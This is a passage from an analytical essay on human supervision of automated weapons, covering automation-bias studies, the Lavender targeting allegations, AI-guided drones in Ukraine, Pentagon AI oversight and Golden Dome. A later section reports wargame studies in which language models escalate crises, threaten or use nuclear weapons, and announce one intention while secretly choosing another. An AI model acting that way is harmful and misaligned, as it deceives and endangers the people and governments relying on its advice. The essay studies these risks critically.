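Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why practice is so hard to provide in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

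Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the ability to do its job. Yet people take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had learned by running the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

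A supervisor who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An air-defence crew that has to judge an alarm within a minute doesn't have that much time.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

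Bainbridge's most serious objection was that nobody can verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why the human's opinion should prevail in a disagreement if the designers chose a computer because human judgment was not good enough.

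She perhaps put this too strongly for weapons. A supervisor doesn't have to repeat the computer's calculation to know that a friendly aircraft is due back at that moment, or to doubt, as Petrov did, an attack by only five missiles. But this depends on the supervisor having information the computer lacks.

### Do people miss more when a computer is watching?

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today (2000). Half had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half used only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

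The students with the aid did worse. When it failed to report an event that their instruments showed, they often missed the event, which psychologists call an error of omission. The students without an aid responded to these events far more often. Some students with the aid also made errors of commission, following a recommendation that contradicted both their training and the instruments.

In *Automation*, researchers compared people's responses to exactly the same events with and without a computer aid. They concluded that the aid itself caused the errors of omission, which might otherwise be blamed on people becoming careless in long, dull tasks. They also found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly.

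An aid can increase the total number of events people catch while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose that people working alone catch 90 events in 100. With an aid, they catch 95 percent of the events it reports and 60 percent of those it misses. If the aid reports 95 of the 100, they will catch about 93. If it reports only 80, they will catch 88, two fewer than they would alone.

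Professional pilots made similar errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in a simulated modern automated cockpit. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about any crew's account of an accident unless recordings confirm it.

### One visible mistake

People can also trust a machine too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while a computer aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

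Overtrust and distrust may both come from expecting a machine to be nearly perfect. Someone who believes it hardly ever fails has little reason to check it, and may take the first visible failure as a sign that it is broken. A machine that is right 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 uses. Its users should expect mistakes, and they can learn little from a single one about whether the machine is better than they are.

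### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied these questions with a military task and a much larger group of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft's features.

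After each answer, most participants received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

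The fall at the upper end is less certain than the rise, because very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, since the advice was often right. Participants had correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of how well a competent supervisor checks it.

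### Cadets and military aviators

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

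When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it less often than the civilians did, an estimated 8.3 percent of the time compared with 18.2 percent, after adjustments for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 percent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. They also answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did were not supervising a weapon.

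The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues call this error algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias, but they seem to overstate it. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received its advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to count a round as a rejection even when the cadet already agreed with the AI's correct advice and had nothing to change.

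A rough correction is possible if the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds and 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, as they were during practice. In the 258 rounds with correct advice, the cadets kept their answer 229 times and changed it 29 times. About 59 of their first answers in those rounds were wrong, so they accepted about half of the corrections they needed. By the same reasoning, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 10 percent of the time. People still seem to reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, but by a much smaller margin than 44.4 to 3.9.

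Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 serving aviators several simulated flying tasks to do at once, with automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, but did not feel that it reduced their workload. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, though with 17 people the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link.

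The aviators were more likely to follow the system's prompts when their workload was high. This suggests that a supervisor who checks a weapon's decisions well on a quiet day may check them less in battle, when the crew has the most to do. That is a problem because the crew may also face the most false alarms then.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

A supervisor with the power to stop mistaken engagements can also stop correct ones. People sometimes reject accurate data, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

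Whether supervision helps depends on how many of the alarms are real. Suppose a supervisor stops 60 percent of false alarms but also mistakenly stops 5 percent of real ones. The table applies these invented rates to a heavy missile attack and to the earlier example of Patriot in 2003.

| Alarms | False engagements without a supervisor | False engagements with one | Real threats the supervisor lets through |
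|---|---|---|---|
| 900 real, 100 false | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| 9 real, 41 false | 41 | about 16 | about 0.5 |

If a missed missile is nine times as bad as a false engagement, the supervisor does more harm than good in the heavy attack, because the 45 missed missiles outweigh the 60 false engagements prevented. In the second case the supervisor is clearly worthwhile, preventing about 25 false engagements and causing half a missed missile on average.

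### Lavender

The best-known recent dispute about human review concerns an AI system called Lavender. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two related Israeli publications, reported that the Israeli army had used it to identify suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. Fortune (2024) pointed out that most warnings about AI in war had concerned autonomous weapons, but Lavender, as the publications described it, did not fire anything, and a person approved each attack.

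The reporter, Yuval Abraham, attributed the allegations to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Dawn's summary, they said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the target was a man. The army allegedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

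In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham later said that the program rated each of Gaza's more than two million people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that the army treated everyone above a chosen threshold as a member. He also said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone.

The Israeli army denied this the same day, according to The Washington Times (2024). The army told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

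The allegation that a program rated people and the denial that the army uses any such program can't both be true. The accounts of human review don't necessarily conflict, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they said happened in practice. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts took or what they looked at. In an earlier statement in November, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the army also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

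That acknowledgement and the existence of some database of suspected militants are undisputed. The error rate, the 20-second reviews and the near-total reliance remain allegations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warned that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim about seconds of review was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

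If the allegations were accurate and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would have taken about 206 hours of work. But the length of the review may matter less than what the reviewer checks. Checking that a target is male cannot reveal that the program has picked the wrong man, however long it takes.

If commanders told officers that they need not examine the evidence, as the sources claimed, the officers were following a policy. The case would therefore also not be a clear example of automation bias, which describes people who fail to check when they are supposed to. Training the officers to be more sceptical would have changed little unless the policy changed too.

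### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training plausibly helps supervisors catch mistakes, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but nobody compared cadets before and after a course. A short introduction to AI could even make people rely on it more, if a little knowledge has the effect that Horowitz and Kahn describe in their survey of 9,000 adults. After the 2003 shootdowns, soldiers who completed new Patriot training still made many of the old mistakes.

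Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Since instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, she wanted them to teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses. She pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators see the fewest faults in ordinary work. An army that buys automation to save on skilled crews would therefore not get the savings it expected.

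Telling people how far to trust a machine changes their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Such descriptions help only if they are accurate, and the researchers had assigned these at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. Explanations can also raise trust too far. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why an aid might err trusted it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

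A display of uncertainty should be most useful when it changes with the state of the equipment, such as the failing IFF on Gettysburg. Bainbridge similarly recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a computer that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. The planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative, by contrast, wanted a system that lost performance gradually. That would have kept more of the shield working but made it harder for a supervisor to notice that something was wrong.

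Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An armed force can't create that feeling as easily as it can assign responsibility.

Slower procedures probably help where there is time for them. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time but also saw less of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Analysts reviewing a list of suspects could spend hours on each name, but a ship's crew facing a missile can't. In the Tornado case, though, a short wait would probably have been enough to prevent the mistake.

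A forced second look makes the supervisor examine the evidence before approving the machine's choice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify a result independently. The aircraft experiments included such a step by making participants give their own answer before they saw the advice, but some still abandoned correct answers. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much worse the results would have been without that step.

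Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made operators perform worse, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A check is most likely to be worth the effort if it uses evidence the machine did not, such as a reading from a different sensor or a call to the unit that controls friendly flights.

Bainbridge did not expect any supervisor to help with failures that develop within seconds. Designers would need a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She concluded that nobody should build the system if designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

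## Does machine learning make weapons more reliable or less?

Machine learning has probably helped some weapons hit their targets more often, but it also makes their failures harder to predict. The crews of Patriot and Aegis supervised programs that followed written rules. After Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, investigators could examine the rules it used to identify anti-radiation missiles and judge them too broad. A program that has learned from examples has no such written rules to examine. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the program's answers are mostly right, and few of those numbers can be interpreted on their own.

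Engineers accept this because written rules work badly for pictures. Speed, height and direction largely describe a missile on radar, but nobody has managed to write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and half hidden by trees.

### From training images to an action

If engineers want a drone's camera to pick out tanks, they typically go through these steps:

1. They collect thousands of images and label each one "tank", "truck" or "background".
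2. They run the images through a program that gives each label a raw score. When the scores favour the wrong label, the training procedure changes the program's internal numbers slightly. It repeats this until errors are rare.
3. They check the program on labelled images that they kept out of the training.
4. They convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, and choose a threshold, such as 0.9.
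5. In flight, the program scores what the camera sees. If the share for "tank" is above the threshold, the drone marks the object on the operator's screen or steers towards it.

A common way to do the conversion is to raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score. If the raw scores for tank, truck and background are *a*, *b* and *c*, the share for "tank" is

*e*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup> + *e*<sup>*c*</sup>).

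Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a share of 0.94. Engineers can adjust the program so that a share of 0.94 means roughly a 94 percent chance that the object is a tank for the images in step 3, but this may not be true for other images.

### Why a wrong answer can get a high score

Snow can hide the edges and shadows the program uses to tell a tank from its surroundings, so the drone may fly past a real tank. Snow can also cause false engagements if the program has learned a misleading clue. If most tanks in the training images stood in churned-up fields and most trucks on roads, the program may treat torn ground as a sign of a tank. A truck that leaves dark tracks across a snowy field could then get a very high score as a tank.

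Camouflage is harder to deal with because the enemy chooses it. Nets and branches can make a classifier miss a tank, and a cheap dummy can make it detect one that isn't there. An enemy who learns which disguises work will use more of them.

The formula can also give a wrong label a high share when the drone sees a new kind of vehicle. Suppose the drone sees a tractor, which was in none of the training images. It looks only a little like a tank, but even less like a truck or an empty field, so the raw scores are 2, −1 and −2. The share for "tank" is 0.94, the same as for the real tank, because the formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores and the shares have to add up to 1 even when none of the labels is right.

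Raising the threshold to 0.95 would reject the tank along with the tractor. Engineers can add a label for unknown objects or make the program reject objects with low raw scores. Both methods help, but engineers can test them only on unfamiliar objects they thought to include.

The usual remedy is to collect images from the new surroundings and retrain the program. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an American think tank's study of Russian and Ukrainian efforts, reports that drones with learned software still need someone to modify and retrain the program for new or complex environments, and generally need an operator to identify the target.

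### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Ukraine has used this technology in combat on a large scale, mainly to steer drones in the last part of their flight. The pilot of a small "first-person view" drone steers it by watching live video from its camera. By late 2024, Russian jammers, which flood the radio link with noise, were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, so pilots often lost control just before impact.

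The newer software lets a drone keep steering towards its target after the link fails. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes this "terminal phase" as the final several hundred metres. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small drones began to get this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range ones followed in 2026.

The best-known figures come from a Reuters report that The Christian Science Monitor carried in 2024. A Ukrainian official said that most drone units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. He predicted a rate of about 80 percent for AI-guided drones. By March 2025 developers claimed to have reached that rate, according to *Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), but the commander of a Ukrainian drone unit reported mixed results from his own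 field tests, and the article's headline called human pilots superior.

Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of AI-guided and human-piloted drones under the same conditions, and jamming could explain the gap between their hit rates. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of the piloted drones before they reach the target. If it brings down exactly half, even a perfect pilot would hit only 50 percent of targets. A pilot with a 40 percent hit rate would therefore be hitting with 80 percent of the drones that escape jamming, the same rate claimed for AI. The software could double the number of hits without aiming any better than a person.

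Guidance that works only near the target would achieve less than that. Suppose that jammers cut off 50 of every 100 drones, 30 of them in the final few hundred metres and 20 earlier, and that any drone still under control near the target has an 80 percent chance of hitting it. Without the software, 50 drones get through and 40 hit, while with it 80 get through and 64 hit. The other 20 would also need to find their own way to the target area, and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes navigation software meant to do this.

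In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without the software's help. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

A hit rate also measures only how often a drone reaches the object it is heading for. Reuters described Mex's target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", so its identity was apparently still in some doubt after the strike. If a drone locks onto a tractor and destroys it, the developers could count that as a hit, although it would be a false engagement by the definitions used for other weapons. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that learned software can steer through jamming, but much weaker evidence that it can choose targets. As long as the operator picks the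 target, the operator is still mostly responsible for avoiding false engagements.

### Can use in the field replace testing?

Parnas doubted the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative because nobody could test it realistically, know its targets in advance or repair it during a battle. The objection about testing largely doesn't apply to drones. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to be confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and at an assumed price of $500 per drone, those trials would cost at most $150,000. By 2024 Russia and Ukraine were both increasing production of small drones into the millions per year, so their forces could collect 300 results quickly.

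The objection about repair also applies much less to drones, because a drone team can examine the failures from one day's flights and change the program before the next. When a drone misses, its owner usually loses only that drone, whereas a missile defense that misses a warhead could lose a city.

His point about unknown targets still applies. If the enemy brings in a new jammer or a new kind of dummy tank, the 300 successful flights show only that the program worked against the old ones. The drone team can learn from the change, which the shield's programmers could not have done. But it learns by losing drones, and the enemy can change its equipment again.

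Fixes made in the field are also likely to reduce missed targets faster than strikes on the wrong target. The pilot usually knows at once when a drone misses a tank. But if it destroys the wrong vehicle, the video may end at impact with the target still labelled "tank", and unless somebody checks, the mistake could enter the next set of training images as a correct example. The problem is greater when a system picks out people, as Lavender allegedly did, because it is often hard to establish afterwards whether someone who was killed was a fighter.

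Frequent updates add a risk, because an error in an update affects every weapon that receives it. A cautious team would try the new version on a few drones first, but a short trial could easily miss an error that appears in only 1 percent of flights. Finding it could take another 300 flights, and a team that needs the update that night may not wait.

Similar pressures affect much larger weapons. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, note that the US Navy updated the combat software of Aegis at sea in 2024. They support such updates, but warn that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can independently assess it, and that a single faulty update could cause failures across many connected systems. Like the Eastport panel, they want more simulation, and they think that a simulator nobody has checked against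 reality can create false confidence. They write that "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent", which is close to Parnas's view. But they conclude that designers should make weapons easy to change once the enemy does something new, whereas Parnas concluded that nobody could trust the shield.

### What the Pentagon knows about its own projects

Field repair works only if someone keeps monitoring how the weapons perform. In October 2026 GAO, the auditing agency that had investigated the false missile warnings and Patriot, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for "responsible AI". The principles, which come from a 2021 memorandum, are nonbinding guidance and include testing and real-time monitoring.

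GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different project, from a field of more than 300. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives their answers:

- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
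- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The answer about monitoring is the most worrying, because a learned program can become less reliable when its surroundings change, even if its code stays the same. The six teams that identified risks may be the better-run ones, since every weapon has risks. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

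GAO did not test any of the weapons, and ten projects are too few to describe 300. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three answers out of ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent for all projects.

GAO found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

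Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than deploying it with imperfections. This may be true of a drone that replaces a worse one, but it is harder to defend for a system that selects targets, because its imperfections can include false engagements.

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, members of Ukraine's armed forces, researchers and people in the defence industry for a study of what slows the adoption of military AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that most systems in use were narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Autonomous drones were improving but still needed a lot of work from their pilots. Steckler wanted the Pentagon to take more risks in buying and trying out equipment,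 and to discard failures quickly. But he also wanted it to modernise testing instead of cutting it, partly because troops will not use a system they do not trust.

Modernising testing would mean involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as a weapon develops. A separate GAO review found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapon spending largely lacked these practices, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

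### Language models as advisers in a crisis

Armed forces are also interested in using language models, the machine-learning programs behind chatbots, to advise commanders and governments. A model used to advise on whether to make a nuclear threat can't be tested and corrected in use, as a drone can, so researchers have relied on simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations. In the situation with no initial conflict, all five models escalated at first,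 and some runs showed sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers could not predict.

Models trained to be safe and follow instructions rarely chose nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate among them, at 0.21 percent of actions, but each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this came to about 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without the safety training chose nuclear attack about 7 percent of the time.

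*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. The share of games in which a model used tactical nuclear weapons ranged from 64 to 86 percent. No model ever made a concession, even when losing, although eight of the available options were concessions or forms of surrender.

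GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Its two all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect. Among its 320 games, 65 percent of those in the basic version ended in war, compared with 100 percent of those in which the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. When the models could communicate, the figure fell to 42.5 percent.

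The largest of these experiments more closely resembles an adviser's work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, nuclear threats or attacks made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Actual nuclear use stayed below 2 percent for every model. The average rate of threats and attacks across models was 31 percent when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. The gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, and the paper does not call it bias.

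They also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Unlike conventional software, language models usually choose their words partly at random. Users can reduce this randomness, which makes the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

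A model that gives the same answer five times may still give a different one later. If it recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time when asked a certain question, there is a 33 percent chance that it won't do so in any of five runs.

### Are the models more warlike than people?

| Experiment | Task | Nuclear choices | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Eight countries, 14 days | 0 to 0.21% of actions (about 7% without safety training) | No |
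| Payne, 2026 | Two rivals in a nuclear crisis | Tactical use in 64 to 86% of games | No |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Single questions about escalation | Threat or use in 8 to 23% of answers, use in under 2% | No |

The experiments with nuclear options had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. The best comparison with experts is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams played out a crisis between the United States and China, and three models simulated such teams. After the first move in the game, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors.

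GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two GPT-4 models were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models' simulated discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

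The experts also had a weakness as a safeguard against unreliable weapons. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on the rules the teams recommended for using it.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The paper does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so low agreement between models and students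 does not show that the models chose badly.

It is also unclear whether current models are more or less aggressive than those of 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 12 later models gave results similar to the earlier ones, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. But the results depend heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games and in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance in each turn would add up to about 28 percent per game. The rest is probably because Payne's players were trying to win a crisis that had already begun.

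Newer models are still sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, while instructions that stressed norms reduced escalation. Escalation included economic pressure and hostile language as well as military moves. A government would write its own instructions, so a model that behaved cautiously in a published experiment might not do so when that government used it.

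Parnas's demand for realistic testing therefore applies to these advisers almost as strongly as it did to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Jensen and colleagues ran 380,000 simulated decisions, but nobody can stage a real nuclear crisis to check whether the results hold there.

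## Is the same case made today for missile defence and nuclear decisions?

The United States is again planning a missile shield partly in space, and officials again argue that people are too slow to direct it. President Donald Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, on 27 January 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes his order as calling for a defence against "any foreign aerial attack". Such a defence would cover ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The American, British, French and Chinese governments have all promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, though a few strategists want more automation there too.

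### What Golden Dome would consist of

The United States now defends itself against intercontinental missiles with a single layer of ground-based interceptors, built to stop a small North Korean attack. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, described it this way in April 2026 at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Golden Dome would add more layers on the ground and in orbit. Its satellites would carry interceptors meant to hit missiles in the boost phase, in midcourse or, for hypersonic weapons, as they glide. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that 12 companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop these interceptors, and that the Space Force plans a first demonstration in 2028.

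New command software would connect all this to weapons the armed forces already own. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described it to the senators as a "glue layer" between older command systems, and said 11 companies were working on it.

He promises an operational capability by the summer of 2028, but for a narrower purpose than Trump's order set out. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the first stage should deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The full system would follow in 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing ground-based system with some additions. The replacement interceptor's first flight test is not due until 2029, which supports this.

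Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly fits the order. The two figures may describe different systems. CBO had to come up with its own design, and one of its directors said the Golden Dome office had repeatedly refused to brief it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026).

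### Who would decide to fire?

Guetlein said in September 2026 that command could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Others go further. Wald, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a firing crew from a dozen to two. Sherman (2025) reported in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, wants command systems that decide without any human input.

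In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme but object that Guetlein described a slider without deciding who moves it. They ask who would judge that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to make the slider move. They also find no contract for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon, although Guetlein says command and control is under contract.

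Their objection matters most for the first stage. A decapitation strike would probably come as a surprise, while the system was still in its peacetime setting. Somebody would have to approve the shots or change the setting within minutes, and the people with that authority might be the targets. In a long crisis, commanders might already have raised the level of automation, and a false alarm would do the most harm at that point.

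Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and offer Israel's automatic air-raid warnings as a model. But a false alarm there only sends people to shelters, and Israel has had thousands of real launches to practise on.

The economics of space-based interceptors also favour automation. In The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, CBO estimates that stopping ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors, because very few would be within reach at any moment. The number depends heavily on time. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by its flying time, and the area it covers grows with the square of its reach. Suppose that CBO's design leaves 120 seconds for the flight. If a person takes 30 of those seconds to decide, 90 remain, and the number of interceptors needed becomes

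7,800 × (120/90)² ≈ 13,900.

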